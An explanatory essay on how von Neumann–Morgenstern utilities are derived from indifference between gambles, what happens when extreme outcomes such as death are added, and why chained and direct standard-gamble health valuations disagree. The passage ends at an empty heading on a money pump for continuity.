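# Utility numbers from indifference between gambles, and what happens when an extreme outcome is added

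## How indifference between gambles fixes a utility number

In decision theory, a utility is a number that represents how strongly a particular person favours an outcome. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, ranks risky options by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) how to derive these utilities from the person's preferences between gambles. Frank Ramsey had made much the same suggestion in 1926, but it had less influence.

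The method starts with a good outcome, a middling one and a bad one. A person compares getting the middling outcome for certain with a gamble between the good and bad outcomes, and the odds of the gamble are adjusted until the two options seem equally good to that person. The middling outcome's utility is the probability of the good outcome in that gamble, on a scale where the bad outcome has utility 0 and the good one has utility 1.

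Most people can make at least rough comparisons between gambles over everyday outcomes. When an extreme outcome is added, such as an early death or an endless happy life, the person has to compare it with every outcome already on the list. Some of these comparisons may have no answer, and others may have answers that are inconsistent with the rest. Explaining what went wrong requires knowing which step of the construction failed.

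### Lotteries and the axioms

An *outcome* is a way things may turn out, described in enough detail for someone to judge whether they prefer it to another. A *lottery*, or gamble, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and (A, p, C) stands for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Crossing a road is a lottery. A lottery's prize may itself be a lottery, in which case the theory multiplies the probabilities and treats the whole thing as one draw. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, treats this as a separate axiom. In his example, £5,000 for three heads in a row must be worth the same as £5,000 for drawing the single yellow ball from an urn of eight, since the chance is one in eight either way. The axiom doesn't allow someone to value the two differently because they enjoy or dread the extra tosses.

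The sign ~ means that a person is indifferent between two options, finding them exactly equally good. This is different from being unable to compare them. A rough test is to improve one option very slightly. Someone who was indifferent will now prefer the improved option, while someone who could not compare the two will often still be unable to. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad, 2023) builds a version of the theory that distinguishes these attitudes. The classical version rules out inability to compare by assuming that, for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent.

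The LessWrong essay *VNM expected utility theory* suggests a looser reading of indifference for cases where the outcomes include things like death. Indifference between two minor options should then mean only that the person would not give up any chance of the important things to get one rather than the other. Someone could be "indifferent" in this sense between red and green socks and still prefer green. Calculating exact utility numbers requires the stricter sense, because if the person has a small preference, the utilities of the two options are only approximately equal.

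The theory puts four conditions on a person's preferences. *Completeness* requires the person to prefer one lottery in every pair or be indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires someone who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, to find X at least as good as Z. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump: a person who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. Completeness has weaker support. For example, a person arguably need not be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty (*Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). A common fallback, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, is that rational preferences may have gaps provided one could fill them without violating the other conditions.

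*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which B ~ (A, p, C). Von Neumann and Morgenstern explained that, however desirable or undesirable an outcome is, making it improbable enough can weaken its influence on a gamble as far as one likes. They thought this plausible, though many people feel that no small gain is worth any chance of death, however slim.

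The remaining axiom is *independence*. Suppose someone prefers lottery X to lottery Y, and a coin, fair or not, decides whether they get the one they picked or a fixed third lottery Z. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* explains that the coin should not change which of X and Y the person wants, since they get Z on tails whatever they choose. Conversely, a preference between the two mixtures (X with Z, and Y with Z) settles the preference between X and Y. If X and Y are equally good, so are the mixtures. One can therefore swap any prize in a lottery for an equally good one without changing the lottery's value. The construction relies mainly on this *substitution of equivalents*.

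Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence condition. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *Independence Condition for Preferences*, describe the great confusion that followed, until Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952. The condition was already implicit in the set-up. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote their axioms for abstract utilities and treated equally good things as the same object, and treating them this way assumes that one can replace another.

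Independence is also the axiom that people most visibly break. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Maurice Allais's problem, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 are then changed to pay nothing in both options, many of them switch to the gamble for $2,500. Those tickets pay the same whichever option the person picks, both before and after the change, so independence forbids the switch. Opinion is divided on whether people should revise their preferences or the axiom should be rejected. Someone who keeps both preferences has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and so no scale on which an extreme outcome could cause problems.

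### From indifferences to expected utility

Let A be a very good outcome, B a fairly good one and C a poor one. They could be three holidays or three jobs. Two of them must serve as *anchors*, the outcomes whose utilities we choose freely to fix the scale. We use A and C, and set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

In the *standard gamble*, a questioner offers a choice between B for certain and the gamble (A, p, C), and varies p. The person keeps B at p = 0.5, takes the gamble at 0.95, and finds the two equally good at 0.9. This *indifference probability* becomes B's utility, so u(B) = 0.9. Continuity guarantees that at least one such p exists. Independence implies that a gamble between A and C gets better whenever the chance of A goes up, so no more than one p can match B.

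The label 0.9 is useful because labels assigned this way also rank every other lottery. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of B or C. Since B ~ (A, 0.9, C), that gamble can replace B, and the lottery then gives A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and C otherwise. Suppose a second lottery gives a 0.3 chance of A, a 0.1 chance of B and a 0.6 chance of C. After the same replacement, it gives A with probability 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.39 and C otherwise. Both lotteries are now gambles between A and C, so the first is preferred because it gives a larger chance of A.

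The figures 0.45 and 0.39 are also the expected utilities of the two lotteries, and this is no coincidence. Suppose a lottery gives outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Replace each outcome Oₖ by its own matching gamble (A, u(Oₖ), C). The whole lottery collapses into a single gamble between A and C, in which the probability of A is

p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

That sum is the expected utility. On this scale a utility is a probability of getting A instead of C, and averaging utilities is the ordinary rule for combining probabilities over two stages, so there is no need to assume at the outset that rational people maximise an average. The full proof in MIT OpenCourseWare is similar, with the best and worst outcomes on a finite list as anchors. A lottery with infinitely many prizes needs more than the four axioms, because the process of replacing prizes would never end.

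### What the numbers mean

Different anchors would have given different numbers, but only up to a point. Suppose v is some other utility function that ranks all the lotteries correctly. Because B ~ (A, u(B), C), it has to satisfy

v(B) = u(B)·v(A) + [1 − u(B)]·v(C) = [v(A) − v(C)]·u(B) + v(C).

The same holds if any other outcome replaces B, so v is u multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who finds a holiday in Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of one in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's utility to Cardiff's.

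Only ratios of differences in utility are therefore meaningful. The difference between B and C is nine tenths of the difference between A and C, whatever numbers we assign to A and C. The statement "B is nine tenths as good as A" is meaningless, because adding 10 to every utility preserves all the preferences and changes the ratio of B to A from 0.9 to 10.9/11. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this to measuring temperature when physicists had thermometers but no absolute zero.

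Von Neumann and Morgenstern only proposed using the indifference probability as an estimate of the ratio between two differences in preference. In their example, someone likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk. To find out whether the preference for coffee over milk is stronger than the preference for tea over coffee, one can offer the person a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass with an even chance of holding tea or milk. If the person takes the coffee, the preference for coffee over milk is stronger. Von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that this method assumes from the start that one preference can exceed another, because the person only says which of two prospects is better, even when a prospect involves chance. They took probability to be long-run frequency so that it would not depend on the person's own estimate.

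They also admitted that the result resembles a definition, writing that utility is practically "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They did not fix an absolute zero or a unit, or compare one person's utilities with another's. They doubted completeness, and conceded that it might be more realistic to allow pairs of alternatives that a person can neither rank nor call equal. A theory without completeness would still be possible, they remarked, with a many-dimensional utility instead of a single number.

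For Stefánsson, a utility is a numerical description of a person's preferences. It does not measure happiness, and it need not correspond to anything the person would recognise in their own experience. Two people who order the options the same way and have the same indifference probabilities have the same utilities, even if one sees the options as ranging from living hell to a dream come true and the other sees them as ranging from bad to quite bad.

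It is disputed whether these numbers measure how strongly someone prefers one certain outcome to another. Stefánsson describes two people who both say they value going from £50 to £100 exactly as much as going from nothing to £50. One accepts an even bet to win or lose £100, and the other refuses because they dislike gambling. The theory has to assign them differently shaped utilities for money, though they say they value money alike. In the example with A, B and C, a utility of 0.9 may mean that B is nearly as good as A for the person, or that the person hates to risk C, and the standard gamble cannot separate the two. Some economists answer that the theory only has to represent choices. Critics reply that a number meant to explain or recommend a choice must exist before the choice does. If a catastrophe has a hugely negative utility, we can infer which risks the person will run to avoid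 or accept it, but not how much suffering, if any, it would involve.

### Adding an outcome beyond the anchors

Suppose a new outcome D turns up that is better than A. The person now compares A for certain with a gamble between D and C, and finds A ~ (D, p, C). Both sides must have the same expected utility, so u(A) = p·u(D) + (1 − p)·u(C), and solving for the unknown gives

u(D) = [u(A) − (1 − p)·u(C)] / p.

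If the person would trade A for as little as a 0.01 chance of D, with C otherwise, then u(D) = 100.

For an outcome E that is worse than C, the known outcomes A and B do the same job. If B ~ (A, p, E), then

u(E) = [u(B) − p·u(A)] / (1 − p).

Suppose E is a catastrophe and the person settles on p = 0.999, so B for certain is exactly as good to them as a gamble with one chance in a thousand of E and A otherwise. Then u(E) = (0.9 − 0.999)/0.001 = −99.

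This one answer also commits the person to many other preferences. For example, with u(E) = −99, the gamble (A, 0.99, E) has expected utility 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, the same as C. So C ~ (A, 0.99, E), although nobody has asked about C and E together. This also follows without using utilities. B is as good as a 0.9 chance of A with a 0.1 chance of C. B is also as good as (A, 0.999, E), which is the same as a 0.9 chance of A with a 0.1 chance of the gamble (A, 0.99, E). These two mixtures are equally good and share the 0.9 chance of A, so by independence the remaining parts, C and (A, 0.99, E), are equally good.

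The same reasoning applies to smaller stakes. Suppose A⁻ is A with a slight blemish that makes it worth 0.000001 less, so that A⁻ ~ (A, 0.999999, C). Since C ~ (A, 0.99, E), we can replace C with that gamble, which gives a 1 in 100 chance of E and is itself reached with a chance of one in a million. The person must therefore find A⁻ exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-100-million risk of E and A otherwise. If the risk is any smaller, the person must accept it to avoid the blemish.

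If the answer had been 0.9999 instead of 0.999, u(E) would have been −999. With the utilities of A, B and C fixed, the formula reduces to u(E) = 1 − 0.1/(1 − p), so each time the tolerable chance of E falls by a factor of ten, the utility gap between A and E grows tenfold.

| Chance of A at which (A, p, E) matches B | u(E) | Chance of A at which (A, p, E) matches C | Risk of E that matches a loss of 0.000001 from A |
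|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −9 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.999 | −99 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.9999 | −999 | 0.999 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.99999 | −9,999 | 0.9999 | 1 in 10 billion |

Few people could say confidently which of these rows describes them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern granted that people conduct their economic lives "in a sphere of considerable haziness", but answered that the same was true of heat and light before physicists measured them. The haziness does little harm for ordinary outcomes, since an error of 0.01 in a person's answer about B shifts u(B) by only 0.01. For E, a difference of 0.0009 in the answer shifts u(E) by 900.

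The size of −99 means nothing by itself. Adding 99 to all four utilities makes them 100 for A, 99.9 for B, 99 for C and 0 for E. On either scale, the gap between A and E is a thousand times the gap between A and B, which is the reciprocal of the one-in-a-thousand chance of E.

### Why one new outcome always fits

Adding a single new outcome cannot by itself make a person's preferences inconsistent. If the person's preferences over finite lotteries obey the four axioms, some utility function u represents them. When a new outcome E is added, we can set u(E) to any real number, keep the other utilities unchanged, and rank all finite lotteries, including those that involve E, by expected utility. Lotteries that do not involve E keep the same expected utilities, so the person's existing preferences do not change.

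The enlarged ranking also obeys the axioms, as any ranking by expected utility does. It is complete and transitive because the ordering of real numbers is. If three lotteries have expected utilities x > y > z, then p = (y − z)/(x − z) lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the middle lottery is as good as a gamble that gives the best one with probability p and the worst one otherwise, so continuity holds. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by a positive number, which preserves their order.

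Since r, the utility of E, could be any number, we can still add a judgement about E. If A is better than B and p is strictly between 0 and 1, the indifference B ~ (A, p, E) gives a linear equation in which r is the only unknown. The coefficient of r is 1 − p, which is not zero, so exactly one value of r solves the equation. We can add more new outcomes in the same way.

All this proves is that a coherent ranking exists. The person may look at it and dislike it, or may have had no firm answer to give about E in the first place. But an actual contradiction needs a further judgement on top of the one that fixed r, or else infinitely many outcomes. In practice the trouble takes four forms:

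- Two indifferences give one outcome two numbers. Someone who answers 0.999 when comparing B with gambles on A and E, and 0.999 again when comparing C with them, has put E at −99 and at −999.
- An indifference does not exist. The person may reject every gamble that includes E, however small the chance, and at p = 1 the gamble is just A, which is better than B. Or the person may be unable to compare B with gambles on E at all. Either way there is no p to put into the formula.
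- Other indifferences force one that the person rejects. The person stands by 0.9 for B and by 0.999 in the gamble with E, and still refuses a one-in-a-billion risk of E to get rid of the blemish in A⁻.
- A contradiction appears only with infinitely many outcomes. Any finite selection of the outcomes and judgements fits some set of utilities, and the whole collection fits none.

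## Measuring bad health twice and getting two numbers

In an online discussion of expected utility, someone who had once had a stroke tried to work out the utility of having another. They put their present condition at 1000 and a much better one at 2000, and considered a gamble that would bring either the better condition or a second stroke. They refused it at even odds, refused it again when the chance of a stroke was 25 per cent, and hesitated at 5 per cent. At 1 per cent they thought they would accept, so they settled on 1.5 per cent as the point of indifference. If x is the utility of the stroke, then

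0.985 × 2000 + 0.015 × x = 1000,

which gives x ≈ −64,667. An answer of 1 per cent would have given −98,000, and 5 per cent −18,000.

They then noticed a mistake. To make the better condition concrete, they had pictured it as being as far above the present as the present was above the month after the stroke. If those two steps are equal, the present lies halfway between the stroke and the better condition, so the stroke has utility 0 and the person is indifferent at a probability of 0.5. But they had turned down the coin flip at once. If the stroke has utility −64,667, the step down to it is about 66 times the step up to the better condition. The two judgements give the stroke different utilities, so they cannot both hold on this scale.

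One could keep both judgements by taking "as far above" to describe how the conditions feel, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not measure. The commenter instead withdrew the answer about risk, because such a relatively small improvement no longer seemed worth even a 1 per cent chance of a stroke. That doesn't settle the matter, because accepting less risk lowers the stroke's utility further, which makes the improvement look even smaller. To fix this, another participant suggested picking a particular good scenario, labelling it 2000, and only then asking about risks.

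### The chained standard gamble

Health economists routinely ask people questions like this to get numbers for states of illness. They use the numbers to calculate quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the quality of health during it. In the usual standard gamble, the anchors are full health, with utility 1, and immediate death, with utility 0.

Few people would accept a measurable risk of dying to avoid a minor or passing complaint, so death is a poor anchor for measuring one. Oliver (2005), in *Testing the internal consistency of the lottery equivalents method using health outcomes*, explains that researchers therefore recommend *chaining*, which means measuring the complaint against a bad outcome milder than death, and then measuring that outcome against death. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (2025) chained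 its questions because people would otherwise have had to weigh a seizure lasting one day against immediate death. The intermediate anchor was a state of very poor health with a utility of 0.1.

Let B be the state we want to value, and C a worse state that is still better than death. If B ~ (health, r, C), then

u(B) = r + (1 − r)·u(C).

*Population-based utility scores for HPV infection and cervical squamous cell carcinoma*, a study of Australian Indigenous women, used this formula to value temporary conditions. A researcher can also test for consistency by measuring B against death and comparing the result with the formula's.

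Suppose a respondent gives C a utility of 0.6 and is indifferent between B and the gamble (health, 0.7, C). Then u(B) = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. If we replace C with its matching gamble, (health, 0.6, death), the chance of death is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The respondent should therefore find B exactly as good as a gamble with a 12 per cent risk of death and full health otherwise. But when the researcher directly compares B with a gamble between full health and death, the respondent accepts a risk of death of up to 20 per cent, which makes u(B) = 0.8.

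The difference can change a decision. Suppose a treatment for B restores full health but has a 15 per cent risk of killing the patient. The respondent should take it if u(B) is 0.8 and refuse it if u(B) is 0.88. Given direct values of 0.8 and 0.6, the only consistent answer to the chained question is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, but the respondent answered 0.7.

### What happened when researchers changed the anchors

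In an early test, reported in *The Measurement of Patients' Values in Medicine* (1982), Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues had 64 patients value a set of health states twice, first using a gamble between perfect health and death, then using gambles with other health states as the outcomes. The values changed significantly. The researchers concluded that the standard gamble was "internally inconsistent" and that this severely limited its use in medicine.

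Most later studies found that chained and direct values agreed when researchers replaced full health with a less good outcome, but that chained values tended to be higher when they replaced death with something milder, as in the example above. Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, looked for the same pattern using lengths of life in full health, because descriptions of illness can be hard to imagine. Thirty people, mostly students, imagined having a condition that would kill them in, say, 10 years. A treatment might give them 40 years or might kill them immediately, and they stated the lowest chance of success they would accept. Each person answered ten such questions in random order.

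| Years of life valued | Outcomes of the gamble | Median utility | Significantly different from the direct value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 years or death | 0.75 | (direct value) |
| 10 | 20 years or death | 0.77 | no |
| 10 | 30 years or death | 0.77 | no |
| 20 | 40 years or death | 0.90 | (direct value) |
| 20 | 30 years or death | 0.92 | no |
| 20 | 30 years or 10 years | 0.94 | yes |
| 20 | 40 years or 10 years | 0.96 | yes |
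| 30 | 40 years or death | 0.98 | (direct value) |
| 30 | 40 years or 10 years | 0.99 | yes |
| 30 | 40 years or 20 years | 0.99 | no |

Even small gaps between the utilities matter, because a utility's distance from the top of the scale is the risk of death a person would accept. A utility of 0.90 for 20 years means accepting a 10 per cent risk of immediate death for the chance of 40 years, while a utility of 0.96 means accepting only a 4 per cent risk.

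Inconsistency also appears when the anchors stay the same and only the form of the question changes. Suppose someone says that £40 for certain is as good as an even chance of £100 or nothing. If a researcher later asks what chance of £100 would be as good as £40, the answer should be 0.5. This holds whatever the person's utilities are, even if they distort probabilities, because the same probability occurs in both questions. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1985) reports four experiments that asked the same people for a sure equivalent and later for a probability, or the other way round, with gains and losses in separate questions. All four produced serious discrepancies, whose size depended on whether the question was about gains or losses and on how willing the person had been to take risks in the first answer.

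In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007) had 65 economics students in Murcia value two states of poor health by five methods, one per session, with sessions at least a week apart. In one session, the students gave the chance of 24 years in full health, with death otherwise, that they considered as good as 24 years in the less severe state, which involved moderate pain and some trouble walking. The median answer was 0.68, which is the utility of that state by this method. In another session, they gave the chance of full health that they considered as good as a 0.35 chance of the same poor health, again with death otherwise. By independence, the answer should have been 0.35 × 0.68, or about 0.24. The median answer was 0.17, which implies a utility of 0.49. Across all the methods and durations, the largest gap between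 two utilities for the same state was 0.39.

People may have answered carelessly because all these outcomes were hypothetical. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026), in *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, tested this with 498 Dutch students and 1,298 members of the American public. They could not make the illnesses real, so they used a "Bayesian truth serum", a scoring rule that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The incentives did not change the standard gamble answers. This is evidence against carelessness, though Baillon and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to explain to respondents why such a rule rewards honesty.

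### Certainty, probability and loss

The three most discussed explanations are that people may put extra weight on certainty, distort probabilities, or care more about losses than about gains of the same size.

Extra weight on certainty would also explain the switch in Allais's problem. Suppose someone's utilities are 0.7 for B and 0.5 for C, but they add 0.1 to any outcome they can have for sure. In direct questions, B then matches a 0.8 chance of full health and C a 0.6 chance. In the chained question, they answer 0.6, because a sure B is worth 0.8 to them and so is the gamble (health, 0.6, C), since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A researcher unaware of the bonus for certainty puts this 0.6 into the formula, with the direct value of 0.6 for C, and gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. This chained value is higher than the direct value of 0.8, which is the direction most of the health studies found.

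Independent evidence supports this explanation. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility performed well away from certainty but failed close to it for about 40 per cent of their subjects. They concluded that a direct preference for certainty explained their results most simply. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, had already proposed comparing gambles only with other gambles, and warned that chaining carries any bias from one answer to the next and may magnify it. In the Murcia experiment, the two methods without a sure option gave lower utilities than the three with one, and they agreed with each other, at least if each extra year of life has the same value. But when Oliver removed the sure option from his questions in the 2005 study, some inconsistency remained, so a preference for certainty is probably not the full explanation.

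The other two explanations come from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose under risk. In this theory, people treat probabilities below about one in three as larger than they are, and higher ones as smaller. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for gains give a 0.9 chance a weight of about 0.71. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues point out in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (2004) that a person who underweights large probabilities will demand too high a chance of success, so standard gamble utilities above about a third will be too high.

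That would inflate most direct values, but it doesn't explain the chained ones. Suppose a person gives direct answers of 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, and distorts probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman estimated but otherwise answers normally. Their answer to the chained question should be about 0.19, which the formula would turn into a chained value of about 0.68 for B, below the direct value of 0.8. In this example, distorted probabilities alone therefore move the chained value in the wrong direction.

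Loss aversion does better. In prospect theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as equal gains. In a standard gamble the sure outcome stays fixed, so people may take it as their reference point. Full health is then a gain and death a loss. The person is indifferent when

p × (gain from B to full health) = 2.25 × (1 − p) × (loss from B to death).

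Someone whose underlying values are 0.64 for B and 0.4 for C will answer 0.8 and 0.6 to the direct questions. In the chained question, they risk falling only from 0.64 to 0.4, and they are indifferent at 0.6. The researcher's formula again gives 0.84.

So a person who overvalues certainty and a person who is averse to losses can give the same three answers (0.8, 0.6 and 0.6), even though the underlying utility of B is 0.7 for one and 0.64 for the other. We can tell from the answers that something other than expected utility is affecting them, but not how to correct for it. In the earlier example, where the chained answer was 0.7, loss aversion alone could explain the answers only if losses counted 21 times as much as gains.

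Hershey and Schoemaker also favoured a shift in the reference point as the explanation. They suggested that people asked for a probability mentally turned a gamble between two gains into one between a gain and a loss, and became more cautious. Random error could also bias the results, but not in the pattern Hershey and Schoemaker observed. They tried five other hypotheses, including regret and anchoring on an earlier number, and none could explain the pattern alone.

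Oliver (2004), in *Testing the internal consistency of the standard gamble*, tried to vary loss aversion by describing the same treatment by either its chance of success or its chance of failure. The failure description produced higher values, as expected if it made people think about losses. But the inconsistency between direct and chained values was equally marked under both descriptions. Perhaps the standard gamble provokes loss aversion however it is worded, or perhaps loss aversion is only a small part of the cause.

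### Correcting the answers

If we knew how much each bias affected a person's answers, we could work backwards to the underlying utilities. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed formulas for doing so in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. They tested the formulas on the discrepancy between utilities measured by asking for probabilities and utilities measured by asking for sure equivalents. They analysed 48 participants, who each answered five questions of each kind. Two other people refused to make the trade-offs. The discrepancy disappeared when the formulas used Tversky and Kahneman's estimates.

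Inconsistencies in chained gambles have been harder to correct. Oliver applied five corrections to his 2003 data. Before any correction, chained and direct values differed significantly in three of the seven comparisons. Correcting only for distorted probabilities raised this to five, which fits the calculation above. The full prospect theory correction left it at three. Correcting only for loss aversion reduced it to one, the comparison between 20 years of life and a gamble on 40 years or 10.

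This success is less impressive than it sounds, because a real difference can easily fail to reach significance with thirty respondents, and the loss-aversion correction spread the values out, which makes differences harder to detect. In the comparison that remained significant, the correction widened the gap between the medians, from 0.90 and 0.96 to 0.79 and 0.88. A person with the median direct answers (0.75 for 10 years and 0.90 for 20) should answer the chained question with 0.6 if they follow expected utility. Loss aversion at Tversky and Kahneman's estimate raises this to 0.72, but the person would have to answer 0.84 to produce the median chained value of 0.96.

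In the Murcia experiment, correction reduced the differences between methods but did not eliminate them. The five methods allowed ten pairwise comparisons for each state and duration. Under expected utility, between six and nine of these showed significant differences. The number fell to between four and seven with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, and to between one and four with estimates fitted to each student. Fitted estimates will always do better to some extent, because they give the theory more freedom to match the data. Bleichrodt and colleagues also tried four rival theories, and none fitted as well.

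Another way to check a correction is to compare the standard gamble with a method that doesn't involve risk. In the *time trade-off*, people say how many years of life they would give up to spend the rest in full health. Van Osch and colleagues used both methods to value six states of rheumatoid arthritis with 45 respondents. Uncorrected standard gamble values were higher than time trade-off values. They fell below the time trade-off values when corrected on the assumption that the illness is the reference point, so that the gamble offers both a gain and a loss, and almost matched them when corrected on the assumption that people see every outcome as a gain. Van Osch and colleagues still preferred the first correction, because respondents had imagined the illness as their current state. They argued that the time trade-off values were themselves too high because people also dislike losing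 years of life, but they had no formula to correct for that.

In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) measured loss aversion, probability weighting and the value of extra years separately for each of 99 students, and used the results to adjust both the standard gamble and the time trade-off. After the adjustment, the two methods no longer differed significantly for any of the three health states. This is the best evidence that prospect theory can reconcile different measurements. But both adjustments use the same estimate of a person's loss aversion and assume the same reference point, so a mistake in either could distort both sets of values while leaving them in agreement.

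### Inconsistent answers and irrational people

These experiments show that many people's answers don't fit any single utility function, and that the deviations usually lean in one direction. They are weaker evidence about any one person, because medians can differ significantly when some respondents are consistent and others are very inconsistent. Hershey and Schoemaker also showed that random errors, passed from one answer to the next, can produce systematic bias in a utility function, although such errors could not account for the pattern in that study.

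The two numbers also contradict each other only if the respondent was actually indifferent both times. In pilot interviews, Oliver found that people sometimes struggled with the idea of being indifferent, so he asked for a minimum chance of success instead. Suppose the respondent in the worked example can say only that B is worth somewhere between a 0.75 and a 0.9 chance of full health. Both 0.8 and 0.88 lie in that range, and which number they give may depend on how the researcher asks. *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants of the standard gamble*, by Brazier and Dolan, reports signs that the procedure partly creates the preferences it is meant to measure. At most, this respondent violates completeness, and their two numbers differ because they had to give a precise answer each time.

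The respondent might also object that the outcomes are described incompletely. Someone who ends up in state C after gambling away something better may also feel regret. If so, the outcome in the chained gamble is worse than the C that the researcher measured against death, and the formula should not treat them as the same. This defence is sometimes fair, but anyone who uses it freely can explain away every inconsistency, and no set of answers would then violate the axioms.

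Even a clear and stable violation would not settle whether the person is irrational, because that depends on whether rationality requires independence. The fact that many people violate the axiom does not weaken the coin-toss argument for it, but its defenders cannot just assume that loss aversion is a mistake. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker keep expected utility as the standard for good decisions and use prospect theory only to correct the measurements, which makes sense if people would reject their loss aversion on reflection. Someone who would endorse it has reason to object that the corrected numbers do not represent their preferences. Lipman and colleagues use similar corrections but decline to call the deviations irrational.

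Bleichrodt and colleagues think it is best, when there is time, to show people the inconsistency and let them resolve it. The respondent who valued C at 0.6 and B at 0.8, and then answered 0.7 to the chained question, could lower the 0.7 to 0.5, raise the direct value of B to 0.88, or lower the value of C to one third. The axioms require a change somewhere but give no reason to prefer any of these over the others.

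## Risking death for a small gain

Most people in these experiments named a probability, though two refused to make the trade-offs. A well-known objection to continuity starts from a refusal of this kind. Let B be a good life, A the same life with one extra dollar, and C death within the day. Nearly everyone prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity then requires some probability p, below 1, at which the good life is as good as a gamble that gives the extra dollar with probability p and death otherwise. At any smaller risk of death, the person should prefer the gamble. Many people say they would refuse it however small the risk.

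The economist Armen Alchian made the point in 1953 using the outcomes of one candy bar, two candy bars and sudden death. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the problem in *Games and Decisions* (1957), as did Michael Resnik in *Choices* (1987). Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) that practically every decision theory textbook mentions it.

If the person refuses the gamble at every p below 1, no real number can be the utility of death. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out, if A, B and C all had real-number utilities, the person would have to be indifferent between taking the gamble and refusing it at some value of p.

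Lowering the utility of death makes this probability smaller but not zero. Set u(B) = 0 and u(A) = 1, so that the extra dollar is worth one unit, and let u(C) = −N. The gamble is then exactly as good as B when the chance of death is 1/(N + 1). If N is 999,999,999, that chance is one in a billion. If N is 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the person must still accept the gamble at any risk of death below about one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. To refuse every such gamble, their utility for death would have to be lower than every real number. Some theorists allow infinite utilities, but these cause other problems.

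### Tiny risks, busy roads and repeated offers

A common reply is that people who reject the gamble imagine the risk as larger than it is. A chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is the chance of guessing a thousand-digit number at the first attempt, and it seems odd to base any decision on so small a risk. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that taking the risk may well be reasonable. But defenders of continuity claim that rationality requires continuity, so they have to show that refusing the risk is unreasonable, and the size of the risk doesn't show that.

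Another reply is that people often accept small risks of death for small gains. They cross busy streets to get to a sale, or drive without a seat belt. Suppose crossing a particular road carries a one-in-ten-million chance of death, and someone thinks it only just worth crossing to pick up a £5 note. If the £5 is worth one unit, their death is 9,999,999 units worse than their present life. This is good evidence against anyone who crosses the road and also claims that no small gain could be worth any risk of death, unless they cross without thinking about the danger. But it has no bearing on the question at issue, which is whether people who stay on the pavement because they think the £5 isn't worth the risk are rational.

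The point about repeated offers is harder to answer. Suppose someone receives a million separate offers of a dollar, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of death. If they refuse every offer, they give up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this a challenging objection, but reply that a single choice may be reasonable even if adopting it as a general policy would be irrational.

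This reply protects the single refusal, but someone who would refuse the dollar at every level of wealth must also refuse much larger sums. They prefer their present life to a gamble on one extra dollar at a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. They would also prefer a life with one extra dollar to the same gamble on a second. By independence, replacing the first gamble's prize with the gamble on the second dollar makes the first gamble worse. They must therefore refuse two dollars at twice the risk. After a million steps, they must refuse a million dollars at a risk of about one in a million.

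Someone who would accept those odds of death for a million dollars must therefore stop refusing them for a single dollar at some level of wealth, or give up independence or transitivity. Someone who would also refuse the million has an extreme but consistent attitude to risk.

### A money pump for continuity

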